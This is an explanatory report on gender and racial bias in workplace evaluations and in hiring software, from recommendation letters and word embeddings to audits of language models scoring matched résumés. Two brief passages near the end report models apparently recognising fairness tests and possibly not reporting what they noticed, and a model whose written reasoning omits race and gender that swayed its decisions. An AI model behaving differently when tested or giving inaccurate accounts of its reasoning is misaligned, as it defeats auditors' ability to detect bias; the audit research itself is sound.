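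Vague reviews can lead to lower ratings that are accurate, because a woman who never learns what she did wrong may perform worse the next year. According to Nittle, Correll's team found that managers gave men specific advice on how to get promoted but were vaguer with women, and often softened criticism of women with praise before giving them low ratings. In *Taking the Time*, Nelson and colleagues (2023) studied written assessments in medical training. According to *Who gets feedback*, a summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, they found that women supervisors gave more thorough and helpful feedback, but women trainees were less likely to receive meaningful feedback from supervisors of either sex.

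### Letters of recommendation

In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), Juan Madera, Michelle Hebl and Randi Martin analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants for junior psychology posts at an American university. Letter writers described women in more communal terms, such as "helpful" or "kind", and men in more agentic ones, such as "ambitious" or "confident". The differences remained after the researchers accounted for qualifications such as publications.

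Madera and colleagues then removed signs of the applicants' sex from the letters and asked psychology professors how likely they would be to hire each one. The professors gave lower ratings to applicants with more communal letters, and agentic words did not clearly help.

The readers seem to have penalised a kind of praise that women receive more often. They could not have penalised applicants for being women, because they did not know the applicants' sex. They may have wondered why someone who had read an applicant's research wrote about kindness. A letter writer can therefore unintentionally weaken a woman's application with this kind of praise, and language models can reproduce the same wording when they write letters. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the wording, so less impressive applicants may simply have received more of this praise.

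### Average differences in ratings

These studies come from a few workplaces, mostly ones where someone suspected a problem. Meta-analyses cover many more workplaces and usually report differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups.

In *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006), Patrick McKay and Michael McDaniel found that White workers scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black workers. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen White worker would outscore a randomly chosen Black worker about 58% of the time. The gap was larger for measures that depended more on cognitive ability. An earlier meta-analysis by Philip Roth, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Bobko (2003) found that Black–White gaps were generally at least as large on objective measures, such as output or absence,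 as on supervisors' ratings.

The gaps between men and women are smaller and sometimes favour women. In a 2012 meta-analysis of field studies, Roth, Kristen Purvis and Bobko found that women received slightly better performance ratings than men (a *d* of about 0.11), but lower ratings of promotion potential. The pattern at the retail chain is therefore not unique to that company. *When Can Women Close the Gap?* (Aparna Joshi, Jooyeon Son and Hyuntak Roh, 2015) pooled 142 studies and found that the sex gap in rewards such as pay and promotions was 14 times as large as the gap in performance evaluations.

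The factor of 14 is large partly because the gap in evaluations is close to zero, so a slight change in that gap would change the ratio a great deal. Rewards also depend on working hours, occupation and career breaks. Still, differences in rated performance cannot explain most of the gap in rewards, which is consistent with Castilla's results. A company that checks only its performance ratings for bias may therefore miss bias in how it rewards employees.

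### Why a gap is not a measure of bias

Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, in a review of research on women at work, describe bias against women as pervasive, including in evaluations for promotion. The small average differences in performance ratings may seem to contradict this, but they neither prove nor disprove it. In simplified form:

gap in ratings = gap in performance + difference in how raters judge equal performance

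Ratings alone don't show how much of a gap between groups comes from performance and how much from bias. A gap of 0.27 could reflect accurate ratings of unequal performance or biased ratings of equal performance. It could also arise if the true gap were 0.40 and raters were lenient towards the lower-scoring group by 0.13. A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because raters might be marking down a group that performs better.

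Objective measures can help separate the two terms. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko's finding is evidence against the idea that supervisors' bias causes most of the racial gap in ratings, since a count of output should not depend on a supervisor's opinion. But accurate counts can still reflect unequal conditions, such as a worse sales territory or, as in the French supermarkets, a biased manager. Selection also matters, because if a company promotes only the very best women, they will tend to outperform the men at the next level, and equal ratings there would be a sign of bias.

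Experiments can hold performance equal by giving evaluators identical work under different names. Amanda Koch, Susan D'Mello and Paul Sackett (2015) pooled 111 studies of simulated employment decisions with 22,348 participants. Evaluators preferred men for male-dominated jobs by 0.13 standard deviations and had no strong preference for either gender in other jobs. The bias was smaller when evaluators were experienced professionals, when they had a reason to decide carefully, and when the information clearly showed high competence. Other additional information did not consistently reduce it. However, participants who judge a stranger on paper lack the history, friendships and interests that influence a real manager.

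A *d* of 0.13 means that a man would outscore an equally good woman about 54% of the time. Such a small preference can matter more in promotions than in ratings because people pass through several rounds of selection. In 1996, Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich simulated a company with eight levels and equal numbers of men and women at the bottom. With a bias that explained 1% of the variance in performance scores, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, women made up 35% of the top level.

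The simulation applies the same bias at every level and always promotes the people with the highest scores. In real companies, some managers correct for bias, and others decide whom to promote before they write the review.

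## How screening software learns stereotypes from text

Hiring software can learn stereotypes in two ways. Developers may build it on general text, such as web pages, in which some words appear more often near the names of one group than another. They may also train it on records of past hiring decisions, so that it repeats the preferences of the people who made those decisions. The best-known studies of both used methods that language models have since replaced. An employer can now ask a language model to read a résumé and judge the applicant directly, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) did in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. The older systems are still useful to study because language models also learn from human text, and the older systems are simple enough to show where a bias comes from.

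### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program calculates from the words that appear near it. "Doctor" and "nurse" appear near many of the same words, so their vectors are similar, although the program has no definition of either word.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them:

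cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *x* × length of *y*)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Real word vectors have around 300 numbers, but two are enough for an example. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. The maximum cosine is 1, which occurs when two vectors point in the same direction.

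Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used cosines to build a version of the Implicit Association Test for embeddings. Instead of measuring how fast people pair names with pleasant words, they measured how similar the vectors were. For each name *w*, they calculated:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

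To compare White and Black names, they then calculated an effect size:

*d* = (average *s* of White names − average *s* of Black names) ÷ standard deviation of *s* across all the names

Here is an example with invented cosines:

| Name | Average cosine, pleasant words | Average cosine, unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Greg | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Jamal | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
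| Lakisha | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The White names average 0.08 and the Black names 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.045, so *d* is 0.08 ÷ 0.045, or about 1.8. To see whether chance could explain such a difference, the researchers checked how often they would get a larger one if they divided the same names into two equal groups in other ways. There are only six ways to divide four names, too few to rule out chance, but about 600 million ways to divide 32.

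The effect size can be at most 2.0, according to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, but not how far apart they are. If every *s* in the example were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.8. A high *d* is therefore compatible with the small differences Gallo and colleagues found when they asked people to rate Black and White names.

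### What the test found

Caliskan and her co-authors ran the test on GloVe, an embedding made from 840 billion words of web text, and repeated it on word2vec, which was made from about 100 billion words of news. A positive number in the table means the first group was closer to the pleasant words or, in the row on careers, to the career words.

| Comparison | *d* in GloVe | *d* in word2vec |
|---|---|---|
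| Flowers and insects | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| White and Black names from an Implicit Association Test | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| White and Black names from Bertrand and Mullainathan, long word list | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same names, short word list | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Men's and women's names, career or family words | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The gender result was about the same in both embeddings. The racial difference also appeared in both, but its size varied greatly, and the age difference disappeared in the news text. Caliskan and colleagues point out that many names are rare in the smaller collection, which makes their vectors less reliable.

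They present the results for Bertrand and Mullainathan's names as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the gap in callbacks. This evidence is weak because the test used the names but not the callbacks, so it could not show whether employers replied more often to names closer to pleasant words.

Pleasantness also differs from both warmth and competence. The long list of unpleasant words includes "jail" and "poverty", which might appear near Black names because the text describes real inequality, even if no writer expresses dislike. The short list, with words such as "nasty" and "awful", still separated the names, though less strongly. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) urges caution about the method as a whole, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and co-authors that it systematically overestimates bias.

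Caliskan and her co-authors measured how close 50 job titles were to female words such as "she" and "daughter", relative to male ones. This measure correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The association between "nurse" and "she" therefore reflects fairly accurately who works as a nurse. But an employer who used it to judge a particular man applying for a nursing job could still harm him, and this would be statistical discrimination.

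These associations also appear outside the web. Charlesworth and Banaji (2021) found consistent gender stereotypes in more than 65 million words from books, films, television and the conversations of children and adults.

### From an association to a decision

An association in an embedding affects people only when someone builds a tool that uses it. The 2016 draft gives the example of a crude program that judges whether a film review is favourable by adding up the pleasantness of its words. If White names are closer than Black names to pleasant words, replacing a Black actor's name with a White one will raise the score, even though the review's opinion of the film hasn't changed.

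A résumé screener that worked like this would favour White applicants in the same way. But a name is only a word or two of the several hundred in a résumé, and a developer could leave it out. The effect on applicants would depend on how the tool combined the words and how close the competition was, and the association test measures neither.

In machine translation, the association did determine the result. Caliskan and her co-authors gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences with the pronoun "o", which can mean "he" or "she". It translated them as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Apart from the occupation, the sentences contained no clue to the person's sex, so the choice of pronoun depended on the usual associations. A résumé contains much more information, which might reduce the effect of stereotypes, as it did for the participants in Heilman and Haynes' experiment on teamwork.

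### Measuring warmth and competence in text

Pleasantness combines judgements that the stereotype content model separates. *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021) provides lists of words for measuring each judgement in text. It divides warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. Each word is marked as high or low, so "friendly" counts as high sociability and "unfriendly" as low. A researcher can score a text by counting the words from each list.

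Nicolas and his co-authors began with a list of 341 words from psychologists' questionnaires. The list covered only 20% of the answers that 201 Americans gave when describing 20 social groups in their own words. The researchers then used WordNet, a database of related words, to add synonyms and antonyms, and included other subjects such as health and appearance. The final list of 14,449 words covered 77% of the same answers and 84% of those in a new sample.

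Nicolas and colleagues found that the dictionary scores predicted both people's ratings on ordinary scales and human judgements of online text. Scale ratings and free descriptions can still differ. People rate doctors and nurses as similarly warm and competent on a scale, but when describing them freely, they mention competence more for doctors and warmth more for nurses. An employer's first thought about an applicant may be more like a free description than a scale rating. A simple word count also makes obvious errors, such as treating "not friendly" as a sign of friendliness.

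Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, used embeddings instead of counts. They averaged the vectors of words such as "friendly" and "sincere" to get a direction for warmth, and did the same for coldness, competence and incompetence. They could then map any other word by its position between each pair of opposites.

To test the map, they checked whether it put 3,159 other words from the dictionaries on the correct side. With the best embedding, it was right for 85% of the warmth words and 86% of the competence words. The warmth figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every word cold would have scored roughly 70%, since about 70% of the warmth words in the full list were on the cold side.

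The researchers also placed 24 groups on the map, using words that crowd workers had written when asked for stereotypes of each group. About two-thirds landed in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted. Surveys place Arabs among the cold and incompetent groups, but on the map they landed on the competent side. Fraser and colleagues think this is because the crowd workers used words such as "dangerous" and "violent", which imply an ability to carry out one's intentions. That ability fits the original definition of competence, but no employer would count being dangerous or violent in an applicant's favour. Someone who uses such a map to study hiring would do better to measure ability and assertiveness separately.

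### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most famous example of the second route, learning from an employer's own records, is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, based on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models covered some 50,000 terms from these résumés, and the tool rated each candidate from one to five stars.

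By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool treated male and female applicants for software and other technical jobs differently. It marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", while common programming skills made little difference. Amazon changed the models to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but could not rule out that they would use other terms to the same effect.

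Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. The tool might therefore have failed even if it had treated women fairly, although people often say Amazon abandoned it because it was sexist.

It is also unclear how many applicants the tool affected, if any. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute this. The report gives no figure for how much the word "women's" lowered a score.

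Dastin also does not say what the models predicted, which matters for explaining the bias. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters interview 20% of each group. Men make up 90% of the interviewees, but a program that predicts who gets an interview would not become more accurate by marking women down. It would if the recruiters interviewed only 10% of the women. The program would then reflect the recruiters' bias or a real difference between the men's and women's qualifications.

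A program that looks for résumés similar to those of current engineers could mark down "women's" even if recruiters had treated every applicant fairly, because few current engineers have the word on their résumés. Goodman describes the problem this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union. A company with biased past decisions needs better labels, while one that searches for lookalikes needs to give its program a different goal. Better labels can be hard to find, since even exact performance records can reflect unequal treatment, as they did in the French supermarkets.

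### Predicting occupations from biographies

Outsiders could not examine Amazon's models, but researchers have studied the same problem with public data. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each biography began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained programs to predict the occupation from the rest. They identified men and women by the pronouns in the biographies.

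They measured bias by the true positive rate, which is the share of people in an occupation whom the program correctly assigns to it. For women who are surgeons:

true positive rate = female surgeons classified as surgeons ÷ all female surgeons

The gender gap is the women's rate minus the men's. One program, which could see names and pronouns, correctly identified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. For every 1,000 surgeons, the result is:

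| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Correctly identified as surgeons | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |

If a recruiter used this program to find surgeons, a female surgeon would be 23% less likely than a male one to appear in the results, so women would make up an even smaller share of the results than they do of surgeons. The same thing happens whenever the smaller group has the lower true positive rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this was the usual pattern across the 28 occupations. The gap correlated at .85 with the percentage of women, so the program tended to miss women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones.

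The researchers also simulated what would happen if the people correctly identified in one round became the candidates for the next. If the rates at which female and male surgeons were correctly identified stayed the same, women's share would fall to about 9% after a second round and 7% after a third. This assumes that women who pass one round are as likely as before to fail the next. That would not be true if an employer reran the same program on the same biographies, because it would produce the same results and nobody else would drop out.

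To find out how much names and pronouns mattered, De-Arteaga and her co-authors removed first names from the test biographies and swapped "he" and "she". A program that only recorded which words were present changed its predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies, and a second program, which averaged the words' embeddings, did so for 12.2%. The embeddings may have added associations from general text to those in the biographies, although the two programs also differed in other ways. The first program used no embeddings, so its bias must have come from the biographies and their labels.

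Those labels were occupations that people had stated in their own biographies, not recruiters' decisions, and most were presumably correct. A program can therefore treat men and women unequally even if it learns from accurate labels, because in an occupation with few women, words that are common in women's biographies are evidence that a person does not work in it. But identifying someone's occupation is easier than judging how good they are at it, and the study did not test whether a program would rank a woman below an equally good man.

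### Words that stand in for gender

To remove words that identify someone's gender, De-Arteaga and her co-authors retrained their programs on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mr". The gender gaps became smaller, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But the gap was still large for some occupations. The correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in an occupation fell only from .85 to .74 for the first program, and from .86 to .71 for the one that averaged embeddings.

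This is because other words also give clues about gender. Suppose 10% of women's biographies mention a husband and 1% of men's do. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, ten out of every eleven people whose biographies mention a husband would be women. Most clues are much weaker, but a program can combine hundreds of them.

To measure how much information about gender remained, the researchers trained programs to predict it from the edited biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation would not reveal gender. The programs were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many words were correlated with gender that a developer could not feasibly delete them all.

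A neural network trained to predict occupations gave more weight to the word "women" when names and pronouns were removed from its training data. When tested on biographies that still contained "she", this network also gave that word more weight than a network whose training data included it. The network's embeddings came from general text and represented "she" as similar to other words about women. Deleting a word from the training data does not remove this information from its embedding, so the network could treat "she" like the related words that remained.

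These weights show which words the network emphasised, but they do not prove that those words caused the gaps. The network also gave some weight to "women" in occupations where it identified men and women equally well. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in people's work. Male and female surgeons, for example, may have different specialities and describe them differently.

A word can therefore indicate gender and also be relevant to the job. "Women's" is irrelevant to an engineer's ability when it describes a chess club, but a surgeon who writes "women's health" may be naming a specialism that the hospital needs. A developer who deletes the word loses that information. The developer can instead keep it and check whether the program makes more mistakes about women than about men, which requires a record of which applicants are women. De-Arteaga and her co-authors could measure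 the gap that remained after they deleted pronouns from the text only because they had kept a record of those pronouns.

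## Language models that score matched résumés

A language model that judges résumés may never have been trained on an employer's past decisions, and it has far too many internal numbers for anyone to check one by one. Researchers can still test it the way Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers. In a matched-résumé test, researchers give the software copies of one résumé that differ only in signs of identity, usually the name, and compare the scores or decisions.

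A language model can score the same résumé under two names, with no memory of the first version when it scores the second, whereas an employer in a correspondence experiment sees each résumé under only one name. Researchers can therefore repeat the comparison thousands of times and detect gaps of less than one percentage point. But each result applies to only one model and one way of prompting it, and companies often replace their models.

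### Results for older models

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn whole résumés and job descriptions into vectors and rank the résumés by how similar they are to the job description. The models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) note in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that Black men did worst in these tests. The percentages measure how often a group was favored, not how much a name changed the ranking. These models only measure similarity, so the result is little evidence of how a chatbot would respond if an employer asked it to judge applicants.

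Jiafu An and co-authors (2025) had chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, score about 361,000 randomised résumés. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, but Black men scored lower. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe these gaps as mild, at 1% to 2%. A test comparing only Black names with White ones could have missed them, because a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women partly cancel out.

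In *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024), Johann Gaebler and co-authors used real applications for teaching jobs and found moderate disparities. According to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, the models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men when only names and pronouns changed.

Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the results are out of date as a description of new chatbots. They remain relevant to any employer still using an old model or a tool built on one.

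### A reversal after 2023

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 older and newer models on the same task. For 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one candidate a Black name and the other a White name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a telephone interview. This produced 24,024 Black–White pairs per model, and twice as many pairs of men and women for 13 of the models.

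The table shows eight of the models. Positive numbers favour White candidates or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain.

| Model | Release | Candidates advanced | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
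| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only pairs in which the two profiles got different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could produce such a split, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

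(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual threshold.

Kline and colleagues found almost the same gap, 2.1 percentage points, among large American employers, but those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 90% of candidates, so a Black name lowered a candidate's chance of advancing by only about 2%. But the model rejected about 10% of Black candidates and 8% of White ones, so rejection was about a quarter more likely with a Black name.

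Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference between Black and White names. In this kind of test, then, current models give little support to the old expectation that software will copy employers' preference for White names.

The claim that bias changed from one generation to the next is weaker, because the study includes only one model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also suggest that models first overshot in favour of minorities and then moved towards neutrality. The three OpenAI models in the table fit that account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

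They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause in training. In their tables, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about .31, but it falls to about −.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the racial gap barely predicts the gender gap among the later models. The racial figures also combine men and women, so they could hide a penalty for Black men like the one An and co-authors found.

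### Choosing between candidates and scoring them one at a time

A model may show almost no preference when it rates candidates separately, but show one when it has to choose between them. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested this with 22 models and 70 occupations. Each model read a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and picked the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that differences between the CVs would cancel out.

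The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women. The preference disappeared when the names were replaced with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and the labels were alternated between the men's and women's CVs.

When the same models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no individual model showed a significant difference. With a gap that size, a woman would outscore an equally good man about 53% of the time. Comparing candidates side by side therefore seems to have enlarged the preference, perhaps because the CVs were so similar that the models had little besides gender to distinguish them.

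The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time. If the effects of order and gender add together, a woman listed first would be picked about 70% of the time, and a woman listed second about 43%. An employer could miss the models' preference for women if the software listed men first.

Other models favor the résumé they see second. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. All four were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. Because the effect of order differs between models, an employer can't correct for it with a general rule and needs to run each comparison in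 both orders.

Roy and colleagues also show that yes-or-no decisions can miss differences that appear in scores. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A name has much less influence than those qualifications, so it probably wouldn't change such a decision either. It could still matter if the candidate were close to the cut-off or if the employer ranked people by score.

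Scores did not differ significantly between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. For example, DeepSeek gave the same surgeon's résumé a 30 under the name "Rahul Damor" and a 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". Such differences went in both directions, but even if they cancel out across groups, they are a problem for the applicant who gets the lower score.

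### A preregistered test of newer models

In 2026, Martin Lukk reported that models favoured minorities when they rated requests for charitable aid one at a time, but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three others, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These are the most recent leading models in these studies, although all three American companies have since released newer ones.

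The researchers took 12 profiles in each field from the AgentFairBench test and paired each with 40 names. The models rated every application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. Before collecting data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and of women's names with men's, in each format and field. About two of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction, after which none remained significant.

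In hiring, résumés with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than those with White names. Their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.5 to +0.2. These estimates make a large average bias unlikely under these conditions.

A null result is informative only if the method could have detected a bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another résumé audit, criticizes researchers for rarely checking this. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish smaller ones from zero. The ratings were more precise than the rankings and could detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations in hiring.

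The small number of profiles is a greater limitation. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the candidate is near the cut-off, and few of the 12 hiring profiles may have been that close. Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings, so there were more chances for a name to change a decision.

The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equally every time, and when asked about the purpose of such requests, they described 89% as tests of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. They described none of the single applications as fairness tests, so recognition does not easily explain the small gaps in ratings, unless the models noticed something they did not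 report.

Listing order again had a detectable effect. When applications varied in quality, the one listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher. That was about twice the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

One of the researchers' own checks shows how an audit can produce a false result. When they reworded the instructions, Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. They then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared Black and White names on the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

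### Realistic context and instructions not to discriminate

The same model can give different results depending on the employer's prompt. Karvonen and Marks first used simple prompts and found almost no bias in models told not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women.

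When the prompt described Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues, who also used yes-or-no answers, measured a gap of only 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's gap was at least 16 times as large in the first test, but the two tests used different résumés and prompts. A figure for Gemini's bias therefore means little without the prompt that produced it.

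The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's phrases about diversity, so that language does not appear to explain them. The models always received one of four versions of instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average across all four. The gaps appeared despite these instructions, but the results don't show whether they would have been larger or smaller without them.

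In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into a standard Japanese format and gave them to five models under 12 pairs of Japanese names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale. With an instruction to ignore names and gender, the advantage was 0.137 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two results.

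Replacing the names with a neutral marker removed nearly all of the gender gap in scores. This was almost inevitable, because the men's and women's résumés were then identical. Hiding names would probably work less well on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender. It also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés with hidden names.

Asking a model to explain its decisions did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In some tests, asking for reasoning before the answer eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the employer wanted only the top 10%. An employer who reads the explanations may find each one sensible and still miss the bias, which is visible only when matched résumés are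 compared.

The wording of the job advertisement also matters. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small open-weight models rate how well jobs suited candidates, and stated each candidate's race in the prompt. Half of the advertisements used inclusive language, and the other half used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Score out of 10, inclusive wording | Score out of 10, "cultural fit" wording |
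|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest score with either wording, so the "cultural fit" language mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive language had given to minorities. Kitahara and Yamaguchi instead describe the larger drop for minorities as a penalty. The models have at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones might give different results.

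### Removing race and gender inside the model

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every piece of the text as a list of numbers called an activation. If the activations for Black and White candidates differ in a consistent direction, a program can remove that difference before the model produces a decision.

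The method has three steps, repeated for each layer and for both race and gender:

1. Average the activations for texts about each group. Subtract one average from the other, divide by the standard deviations, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
2. Find how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint *b*.
3. Replace every activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is how far *v* lies along *u*.

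For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, with equal standard deviations, and the averages were (4, 1) for White candidates and (2, 1) for Black candidates. The direction *u* would be (1, 0), and the midpoint *b* would be 3. If the same résumé gave (3.8, 5) under a White name and (2.2, 5) under a Black one, both would become (3, 5). The second number, which might represent work experience, would stay the same.

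Moving activations to the midpoint worked better than setting the race component to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The correction usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5.

The correction also reduced a gap that did not depend on names. Some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial texts, so the correction did not rely on features of these résumés.

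The correction lowered two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than half a percentage point, and two Gemma-3 models' scores by 1.1 and 3.7 points. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. These results are reassuring, but they don't show whether the corrected models picked better or worse candidates. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who rents a closed model can't apply it, although the company that runs the model could.

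### Different signs of the same group

Most of these tests use names, as the field experiments did. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether other signs of race and gender give the same result. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They indicated the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations or an explicit label such as "Black male".

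For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue to the user's race changed the answer. The changes correlated at about .98 between Black and White users identified by the same type of cue, but only about .66 between users of the same race identified by different types. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users.

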